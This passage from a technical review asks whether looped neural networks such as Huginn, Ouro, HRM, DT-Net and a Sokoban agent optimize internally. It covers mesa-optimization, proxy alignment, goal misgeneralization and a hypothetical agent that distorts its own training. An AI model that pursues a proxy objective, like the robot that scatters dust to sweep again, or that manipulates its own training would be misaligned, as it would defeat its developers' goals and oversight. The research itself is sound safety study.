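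The fourth explanation is that training affects a model's behavior only at the depths it samples. Parcae's predictions stop improving at about its average training depth. When Prairie and colleagues drew a separate number of iterations for each sequence instead of one for the whole batch, the loss after one iteration fell from 8.99 to 3.38, while the loss after eight barely changed. The choice of training depths clearly matters, though this comparison concerns shallow runs.

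This explanation fits Ouro, whose accuracy on most tests starts to fall soon after its training depth of four. It can't explain Huginn, which levels off at about half its average training depth. Even after Yang, Han and colleagues trained Ouro to settle, it still got worse beyond four iterations, so stability isn't enough to produce further gains.

A direct test would give Huginn questions that contain all the necessary facts and have one-token answers, then lengthen the chains of reasoning beyond any in its training. If accuracy on the longest chains kept rising well past 32 iterations, the questions in ordinary tests would mostly explain the leveling off. If accuracy stopped rising at the same depth as before, the method Huginn learned in training would be the more likely cause.

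## Whether settling to a fixed point is optimization

A path-independent network reaches the same final state wherever it starts, much like gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to make something an optimizer. The question is harder to resolve because almost any system that settles can be described mathematically as minimizing some quantity.

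### Definitions based on behavior

Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and that keeps doing so after a disturbance. The main example in Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². Each step is

x → x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

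Someone with a debugger can overwrite x while the program runs, and it will still arrive at the square root of two if the new value is in the basin of attraction. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, since overwriting x with −1 leads to the negative root and 100 makes x diverge.

Bansal and colleagues did much the same to their maze solvers by swapping in the state from a different maze. As long as the problem stays fixed, a path-independent network meets Flint's definition almost automatically. The basin contains every possible state, and the targets are the states where the network ends up. Flint allows the targets to form a cycle, so a network like DT-Net, which usually alternates between two states, can still qualify. A maze solver without input injection is more like Flint's billiard table, where moving one ball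 mid-roll changes where the balls come to rest.

Flint also counts a ball rolling into a valley and a growing tree as optimizing systems, and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. The size of a network's basin is a poor measure of how much it optimizes. If we added 1,000 numbers to the latent state and had the block reset them to zero at every iteration, the basin would become vastly larger without the network doing anything new.

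Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has published two counterexamples to definitions of optimization based only on results. One is the bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues also use. The other is a person's liver, which keeps the person well enough to earn money but isn't optimizing for income. Flint's definition excludes the cap because water that has escaped doesn't go back into the bottle. Flint replies to the liver example that we should ask whether the whole system optimizes, since the question often has no answer for a single part. Filan concluded instead that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system.

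The body needs the liver, but that doesn't make the liver an optimizer. Similarly, if accuracy falls when researchers remove a component from a network, they know that the network needs the component, but not that it evaluates or chooses anything.

### Definitions based on structure

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings, which must include a search over possibilities and an explicitly represented objective. A path-independent network may have neither. The averaging rule, for example, is path independent but has no alternatives to choose from. DT-Net also recovers from disturbances, but it seems to have learned dead-end filling, which doesn't compare routes.

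Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioral objective if we accept trivial ones, such as a score of 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else. They focus on search because they expect systems that search to have more coherent objectives, but they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

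Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Selection vs Control* that "optimizer" covers two things. A selection process produces candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and can try as many as time allows, because only the final choice matters. A control process has only one chance, like a heat-seeking missile that follows a single path, where every turn affects which turns are possible later. Thermostats and plants are also controllers, and they can work without representing a target.

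Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, and Demski doubts that it should be so narrow. A controller could pursue the wrong thing very effectively without ever comparing options, although it wouldn't deceive anyone through an explicit plan.

A network that settles shares some features with both a thermostat and a selection process. Like a thermostat, it follows one path and corrects deviations from it. As is typical of selection, a wrong answer at the tenth iteration does no lasting harm if the network has corrected it by the thirtieth. Demski counts gradient descent as selection, even though it only makes small changes to one candidate. By that standard, a network would be doing selection if its intermediate states were candidate answers and its updates depended on how good those answers were. If the updates only repaired local inconsistencies, the network would be closer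 to a thermostat.

The Sokoban agent is a controller in the game, where a bad push may be permanent, but it may also do some selection in its latent state before it moves. Demski points out that chess programs similarly combine the two by running a search inside a controller.

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) object to applying Flint's definition inside a network. An image classifier maps a huge variety of noisy pictures to a few labels, layer by layer, but few people would call this the kind of optimization that worries safety researchers. NicholasKees and janus also warn that real search may be hard to recognize. Someone planning a long trip starts from constraints, such as the need to book a flight, rather than listing complete itineraries and ranking them. A network could likewise search without ever representing two complete answers.

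They had a particular reason to doubt that ordinary transformers learn to search. A layer can't pass information back to itself, so training would have to learn a separate copy of the evaluation function at every depth where the network used it. A looped network can reuse one copy at every iteration, which makes this reason much weaker.

### When an update follows a gradient

Zucchet and Sacramento note that researchers have often described converging networks as minimizing an energy, in work going back to the 1980s. For any particular network, we can ask whether its update really is a step of gradient descent. One iteration changes the state by

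g(z) = f(z; x) − z

If this is plain gradient descent, then g(z) = −∇E(z) for some scalar function E, with the step size included in E. The sensitivity of the i-th number in the update to the j-th number in the state is then

∂g_i/∂z_j = −∂²E/∂z_j∂z_i

The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function, so swapping i and j gives the same value. The Jacobian of g, which collects all these sensitivities, is therefore symmetric. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric at every possible state, then g is the negative gradient of some function E.

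A rule for two numbers shows how a system can settle without meeting this condition. Let z = (x, y) and apply z → Az + b, with

A = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]] and b = (1, 0)

The new x is 1 − 0.5y, and the new y is 0.5x. The only state that doesn't change is (0.8, 0.4).

| Iteration | State | Distance from (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.894 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.224 |
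| 3 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.112 |
| 4 | (0.75, 0.375) | 0.056 |

The distance halves every time, from any starting state, so the rule is path independent. Its update is

g(x, y) = (1 − x − 0.5y, 0.5x − y)

Raising y by 1 lowers the change in x by 0.5, whereas raising x by 1 increases the change in y by 0.5. The Jacobian therefore isn't symmetric, so g is not the gradient of any function.

If E existed, a walk around the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) would have to return to the same value of E, because it ends where it began. But adding up the downhill slope along the four sides gives drops of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, which would leave E 1 lower at the end than at the start. The rule follows a spiral, with each step pointing about 27 degrees to one side of the direct line to the answer.

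In a simple recurrent network, symmetry depends on the weights. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) gives an energy function for such a network when the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) states the converse, that a network with an energy function must have a symmetric Jacobian.

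Brains appear to break this condition. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) explains that a cortical neuron either excites other neurons or inhibits them, but not both, so a network with both kinds can't have symmetric connections. Such a network may have no energy function. The paper nevertheless gives a condition on the weights under which, for any constant input, the network reaches the same equilibrium from every starting state. This amounts to path independence, and the condition doesn't require an energy function.

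Attention layers are harder to analyze. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) says that there is no systematic way to construct an energy function, and that it isn't clear whether one can be found for realistic attention with normalization. States have also oscillated in experiments. The paper therefore studies the Jacobian directly.

Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers per token, so symmetry would require almost 14 million pairs of sensitivities to match, even for a single token. Ordinary training doesn't enforce any of these matches. A looped network is therefore unlikely to be doing exact gradient descent on its whole state unless someone designed it to.

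But a network can still optimize if its Jacobian isn't symmetric. Preconditioned gradient descent moves by −P∇E, where P is a symmetric matrix that rescales the gradient. The Jacobian of this step is −PH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E, and the product of two symmetric matrices usually isn't symmetric. A symmetric Jacobian may also be very weak evidence of optimization. A rule that updates a single number always passes the test, because its Jacobian has only one entry. Even counting, x → x + 1, is gradient descent on E(x) = −x.

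### Why something always goes down

A Lyapunov function is a scalar that falls at every step of a converging process and is lowest where the process ends. The spiral follows no gradient but still has a Lyapunov function, the squared distance from (0.8, 0.4), which falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step.

We can build such a function for practically anything that settles. Suppose z* is an asymptotically stable fixed point, which means that states starting near it stay near it and converge to it. Add up the squared distances from z* over the whole remaining run:

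V(z) = ‖z − z*‖² + ‖f(z) − z*‖² + ‖f(f(z)) − z*‖² + …

One iteration removes the first term and leaves the others, so

V(f(z)) = V(z) − ‖z − z*‖²

V therefore falls at every iteration until the state reaches z*. For the spiral started at (0, 0), V falls from about 1.07 to 0.27 in the first step. If the states approach z* so slowly that the sum is infinite, replacing the squared distance with a function that shrinks faster makes the sum finite.

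Mathematicians call results of this kind converse Lyapunov theorems. *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) credits Massera with the first main one, for systems that change continuously in time. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) explains that Lyapunov's method is attractive because it can establish stability without solving the system's equations. The function V above lacks this advantage because we need to know the answer and the rest of the run to compute it.

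Anil and colleagues relate path independence to global stability in control theory, which Lyapunov functions can establish. A path-independent network with an attracting fixed point therefore minimizes something, but saying so adds almost nothing to the fact that it settles. Similarly, when a person finds the square root of 1,369 digit by digit, the number of digits left to write falls at every step, but nobody would call minimizing that number the person's objective.

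We can even redescribe the motion as gradient descent. The direction of steepest descent depends on how we measure distance, and *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) shows how to choose a measure that fits the system. If a system changes continuously and has a smooth Lyapunov function, some measure of distance always makes the system's motion the direction of steepest descent on that function, except where the motion stops. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* proves a related result, that the motion equals a matrix times the gradient of the Lyapunov function. For the spiral, the matrix is A − I and the function is half the squared distance from the answer.

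These descriptions aren't unique either. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) finds that the same equations of motion can generally be written as gradient descent in several ways. In the spiral, we could count the squared error in x twice, and the total would still fall at every step. The weighted and unweighted totals rank unfinished states differently. A state off by 0.3 in x is closer to the answer than one off by 0.4 in y, but it scores worse when squared errors in x count double. Because the rule lowers both totals, we can't tell which one it "really" minimizes by watching it run.

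If the block is a contraction, the residual is a Lyapunov function: it falls at every iteration, and you can compute it from the current state without knowing the answer. Whether it is a meaningful objective depends on the fixed-point equation. In the spiral, that equation amounts to x + 0.5y = 1 and y = 0.5x. The residual measures how far the current state is from satisfying these two equations, so it is a meaningful objective for someone who wants to solve them. In a Sudoku network, the fixed-point equation comes from training, and a wrong grid can satisfy it exactly.

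### Tests that a network could fail

For "this network minimizes E" to tell us something, E has to do more than fall. Four tests would make the claim more informative:

1. We can compute E for an unfinished answer without running the network to the end, and E measures something other than whether the state has stopped changing.
2. If we change E but leave the problem alone, the iteration moves to a different answer, one that scores well on the new E.
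3. The network represents alternatives and drops the ones that score worse.
4. A single E, chosen in advance, predicts what the network does on new inputs, including its mistakes.

Flint's square-root program passes the tests of reading, redirecting and predicting. We can compute (x² − 2)² for any x, and changing the 2 inside the brackets to a 3 makes the program compute the square root of 3. But it fails the test of comparing alternatives, because it keeps only one estimate and never rejects anything. So failing a single test doesn't rule out optimization.

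Passing one test is also not enough. In dead-end filling, the number of open squares falls in every round until the algorithm finishes, and it is easy to count. But if the algorithm were minimizing that number, it would block the entire maze, which it never does.

The redirection test resembles what Flint calls retargetability, meaning that a tiny change to a system can give it a new target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because someone can edit the destination in its memory, while a ball in a valley isn't. In a network with input injection, flipping one input bit moves the state to a new answer, as does changing c in the averaging rule x → (x + c)/2. Both seem to pass the test easily, but they only alter the question, and the test has to alter what counts as a good answer. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search procedure to take its target as a separate input,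 which researchers could then look for and change.

The table applies the tests to the networks for which there is some evidence, along with the language models.

| Network | Objective readable in advance | Changing it redirects the network | Alternatives compared | Predicts new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy diffusion, Sudoku | Yes, by design | Probably, but no reported test | Yes, it rejects steps that raise the energy | Partly, including some wrong grids |
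| One layer of linear attention, regression | Yes, squared error | No reported test with another loss | No, it improves one prediction | Yes |
| DT-Net, mazes | None found | No reported test | No sign of it | Path length fails when there are loops |
| HRM, Sudoku | Count of repeated digits, proposed after training | No reported test | No clear sign within one run | Weakly, since the count can rise during a successful run |
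| InfiLoop, Sudoku | Learned score for each update | Removing the score hurt accuracy, but nobody replaced it | It weighs each proposal against the old state | Unknown for wrong grids that the network is confident in |
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | Strength of a route's activation | Edits changed the plan, not the objective | Yes, for the route of a single box | Partly, but strength doesn't track route length |
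| Huginn and Ouro, language | None identified | No reported test | Unknown | No reported test |

Energy diffusion has the strongest case for internal optimization because its designers supplied the procedure for minimizing the energy. Among the networks not designed to optimize, linear attention has the best-supported objective, and the Sokoban agent shows the strongest evidence of comparing alternatives.

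The main evidence that Huginn optimizes internally is that nearly all tokens settle. This is weak evidence, because a network that simply carried out a fixed series of corrections could also settle, and by the converse theorems it too would have a Lyapunov function.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. One example is Rodrigues and Kang's finding that HRM didn't seem to use the information about rule violations that their probes detected. NicholasKees and janus warn that experimenters often start with a general hypothesis, such as that a network considers candidates, but test a much narrower one, such as that it stores candidates where a linear probe can find them. A positive result can also mislead if the probe detects something that only correlates with the feature of interest.

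Redirecting has the least evidence, partly because researchers have to find an objective before they can change it. The benchmarks also make it hard to test. A proper Sudoku has one solution and a maze without loops has one route, so changing the objective can't lead the network to a different valid answer. Sudokus with too few clues would work better because they have several solutions. Researchers could train a second InfiLoop scorer to prefer some of these solutions, such as those with no repeated digits on the diagonals, and replace the original scorer with it while leaving the rest of the network alone. If the network then settled on the preferred solutions more often, that would be good evidence that the scorer works as an objective. If nothing changed, the block might never have proposed those solutions, so researchers would also need to record which grids it proposes along the way.

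## What the objective would be, and whether it concerns the outside world

Anyone can write down an objective for a looped network after the fact, so a candidate is informative only if it predicts what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, present each iteration of Huginn or Ouro as a step of gradient descent. They treat the block's output as a target t, hold it fixed for the calculation, and use the objective −o·t, where o is the block's input. The gradient is −t. With a step size of 1 and enough weight decay to erase the old state y, one step gives

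y_new = (1 − 1)y + t = t

The target is the block's output, so the method works for any loop. In the counting rule, the target is 10 when the state is 9 and 11 when the state is 10. The objective changes at every step so that its target is always the next state.

The framework helps with design. Huang, Jiang and colleagues used it to derive a loop called OperLoop, which did better on average at generating text than the other models they trained with the same compute. But the framework doesn't predict how Huginn will answer an unfamiliar question.

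### Residuals, learned energies and the rules of Sudoku

If a network's objective were to make the residual small, it would settle as readily on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones and would not tend to leave a stable wrong answer. Spurious attractors in Sudoku fit this prediction, and they also show that a small residual is a poor substitute for solving the task. But DT-Net, which solves mazes while alternating forever between two states, doesn't fit, and neither does HRM, which moves away from correct answers on very easy puzzles.

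Huang and colleagues, who trained the Equilibrium Reasoners, call convergence a "learned proxy" for correctness. They describe training as a process in which updates to the state search for a reachable point with a low residual, while updates to the weights make such points decode to correct answers. If the network does optimize the residual, it is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call proxy alignment, in which the mesa-objective merely correlates with the base objective in training. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep again.

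The objective could also be a learned energy whose low points decode to the answers in the training data. Ren and Liu point out that HRM can't be descending the training loss, because it doesn't have the correct answer when it runs. A learned energy would be reliable near the training data but could have low points anywhere else. This fits well with HRM's failures on nearly complete grids, which training on easier puzzles fixed. Ren and Liu compare HRM's original training to that of a diffusion model trained only on the noisiest images and the clean ones.

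Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, propose a related objective for the Tiny Recursive Model. In reinforcement learning, policy improvement means changing a decision rule so that it earns at least as much reward as before. They compare the network's probabilities before and after a step and score each possible answer by the logarithm of the ratio. Here is an invented example for one Sudoku cell:

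| Digit | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

Asadulaev and colleagues prove that relying more on the step lowers the error exactly when the correct digit's score is above the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. In this example, the scores are the same whether the answer is 7 or 3, but the step lowers the error if it is 7 and raises it if it is 3. The scores are derived from the change the network makes, so they would favor any change. Whether the step helps therefore depends on whether training makes the scores agree with the right answers, as Asadulaev and colleagues recognize. They trained the network to match a less corrupted version of the solution at each step, which cut the number of forward passes by a factor of 18 with no loss of performance, so many of the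 original steps were apparently doing little.

If HRM's objective were the rules of Sudoku, it should do well on any legal puzzle and easily solve a grid with one empty cell, but it sometimes fails on such grids. Relabeling the digits also changes which puzzles it solves, although the rules treat all digits alike. This is weaker evidence that its objective is something other than the rules, because a network could have an objective that treats all digits alike and still search in a way that depends on the labels.

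Training on easier puzzles made HRM more consistent. When Ren and Liu blanked out the same row in different grids, the latent states followed nearly identical paths, which they take as a sign that the model had learned more general rules. But a general procedure for filling in a row doesn't have to involve counting violations and trying to reduce them.

### Three diagnoses for a maze with loops

Training on loop-free mazes can't distinguish between several objectives, a problem Hubinger and colleagues call unidentifiability. Suppose a maze has a loop that offers two routes to the goal, of lengths 8 and 11.

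| What the network might have learned to mark | Loop-free maze | Maze with two routes |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest path | The only path | The route of length 8 |
| Any path from start to goal | The only path | Either route |
| Every open square outside a dead end | The only path | Both routes |

Knutson and colleagues show a maze with loops whose shortest path has length 8. Their equilibrium network, IT-Net, marked a valid path of length 11, as it might if its objective were to find any valid path. DT-Net's output kept the loops, as dead-end filling would. A single maze doesn't establish what IT-Net learned, but it shows that two networks can fail in ways that suggest different objectives.

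Knutson and colleagues suggest goal misgeneralization because the failure is orderly in this way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. One agent that had learned to collect coins in a video game still got through changed levels skillfully but no longer went after the coin. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent stops acting effectively.

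DT-Net could be pursuing a wrong objective well, pursuing the right objective badly, or following a rule without any objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for the first possibility. The model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behavior must instead be consistent with some other goal. The test also counts capabilities that appear only after some tuning.

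DT-Net passes the second half of this test on mazes with loops, because its output usually matches that of dead-end filling. Nobody has shown that it passes the first half. Knutson and colleagues got much better results from networks trained on a few mazes with loops, but those networks started from random weights, so the results don't show that the published DT-Net could already find shortest paths among loops. Fine-tuning the published network on a few such mazes would be a fairer test.

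DT-Net's failures are harder to explain by a wrong objective when the maze has no loops and its start has several open neighbors. All three objectives in the table require the same answer on these mazes, yet DT-Net fails on 28 percent of the 9×9 ones, so if it has one of these objectives, it optimizes for it poorly.

A learned local rule with no objective could explain both failures, since it would leave loops in place and might depend on the start having a single exit. Saying that DT-Net maximizes the number of squares on which it agrees with dead-end filling would only restate the rule. DT-Net seems closer to another case that Langosco and colleagues mention, an ordinary classifier that relies on an unreliable feature. Here the feature would be whether a square lies outside every dead end.

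*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that goal and capability failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, since pursuing a wrong goal can make a system less capable. But improving a system affects the two differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its plans and then scores them. Better predictions should reduce this agent's capability failures, but if its scoring is wrong, they could make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

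The Sokoban agent's failures on large levels look like capability failures by this standard. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend its paths by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level after training only on 10×10 boards. This strengthened the spread of the plan without changing which squares counted as targets. Running DT-Net for longer on mazes with loops changes nothing, so its failures there don't seem to come from approaching the right answer too slowly.

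### Objectives about the state and about the world

An objective can concern the network's own state, its output or something outside the network. The residual concerns only the state, and a count of repeated digits concerns the output grid. Getting a box onto a target concerns a future position on a board, which the agent can bring about only by acting.

A discussion of the essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* suggests treating an algorithm as purely internal if none of its operations happen because of their expected effects through the real world. This test applies to the trained algorithm itself, so showing that training never rewarded such effects makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out.

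A network trained to solve mazes or Sudoku has little opportunity to learn an objective about the outside world. Its answer doesn't change the puzzle, and it receives no information about how the answer is used. The Tiny Recursive Model feeds its current answer back into the next step, but this happens inside the network. Even if such a network searches, it appears to search over grids and latent states.

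The Sokoban agent's moves change the board it sees next, and Bush and colleagues could redirect its boxes by editing its plan. The plan therefore refers to future events in the game and helps cause them. In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer. They also accept transformers that fit a regression to their input as mesa-optimizers, but they don't consider those transformers agents.

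The Sokoban agent's objective doesn't seem to be the reward. In the test with two unfinished routes, it chose the one that was six squares longer, which reduced its reward by at least 0.6 points. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this departure from the training reward benign.

Hubinger and colleagues had predicted something like this. Training can build in a proxy that usually leads to reward, so that the network doesn't have to compute what leads to reward each time. In Sokoban, an agent with the proxy "take the route that connects first" doesn't have to count steps.

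Language models fall between these cases. If Huginn or Ouro internally optimized next-token accuracy, extra iterations should keep improving predictions on unfamiliar text, or at least not make them worse. Ouro's decline past four iterations counts against this. A model also doesn't have access to the next token when predicting it, so at most it could optimize an internal estimate of accuracy, such as its own confidence. Such a model might become more confident in wrong predictions as it iterated.

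When people use a language model, the text it writes becomes part of its later input, so it could in principle choose a word because that word would make the following text easier to predict. Ordinary pretraining discourages this. Suppose the next word is "rain" with probability 0.7 and "snow" with probability 0.3, and that text about rain is easier to continue. Predicting 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.61. Raising the prediction for "rain" to 0.9 increases the average loss to 0.76. This doesn't make later words easier to predict, because the training text is fixed and continues the same way whatever the model predicted.

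The per-token loss can still reward a model for preparing for later words, because later tokens can attend to the latent states of earlier ones. This influence stays inside the model and does not change the text. The argument no longer holds when training rewards complete answers that the model has written, since each word then affects the rest of the answer and the reward.

Predicting text could also encourage internal optimization because people pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behavior might require something like human judgment, including motives. A language model might therefore represent how someone would plan a trip without having the trip as its own goal. To show that the model has its own objective, researchers would have to find one that persists when the model predicts different people.

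### Whether iteration favors learned search

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training should produce a network that searches. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose that training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits building a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs, and divide the rest among the situations. The total for each situation is

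(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, training alone provides 1,000 bits for each, and the best amount of search raises this only to 1,002.5. With 1,000 kinds, training alone provides 10 bits for each, but a network that can do 20 bits of search reaches 29.6, and one that can do 80 reaches 83.6. Computing power limits how much a network can search, and more iterations raise that limit, which should make learned search more worthwhile in a varied environment.

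The maze solvers weaken the assumption that every situation needs its own policy, because a single procedure, dead-end filling, solves every loop-free maze. Hubinger and colleagues recognize that simple rules are likewise enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe. Dead-end filling also weakens their argument that pressure toward compact programs favors search, which they illustrate with a maze, because it is compact and general but doesn't compare routes. Weight sharing may favor short procedures that can be repeated, whether or not they search.

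Training a network on its answer after every few iterations may also discourage search. Ren and Liu argue that HRM's training pushes each segment to solve the whole puzzle at once. A search sometimes has to abandon a nearly complete answer before it finds a better one, and this training penalizes the temporary loss of accuracy. Even so, some of these networks do abandon wrong answers after many segments.

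More recent evidence shows that training can move work out of the loop. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained language models in which a backbone network proposes a state and a solver then iterates from it to a fixed point. As training continued, the proposals came closer to the fixed point, an effect they call equilibrium internalization. With the solver switched off, their 140-million-parameter model did at least as well as a Parcae model of the same size with eight iterations. The designs differ, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much work moved, but it suggests that a network that can iterate may still learn to need very little iteration. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expected training to do most of the optimization in models that use far more computation in training than when they run.

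They also raised the problem of reachability. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, but a search procedure may need several working parts before it improves performance at all. The Sokoban agent shows that this isn't always a serious obstacle. Its rules for extending and pruning paths are local, and even a partial path can help it choose a move, so training could improve the parts gradually.

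*Against Boltzmann Mesaoptimizers* takes it as practically certain that gradient descent can produce weak mesa-optimizers, such as a component that learns least squares. It also accepts that some very large network could contain an agent that deliberately distorts its own training. But such a network isn't likely just because it could exist and training could conceivably reach it. The title refers to Boltzmann brains, minds that could in theory assemble themselves by chance but that nobody expects to see.

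The essay argues that most of the interesting questions lie between these extremes. The Sokoban agent falls between them because it plans future positions on a board, but nobody has reported any sign that it represents its training or tries to influence it.
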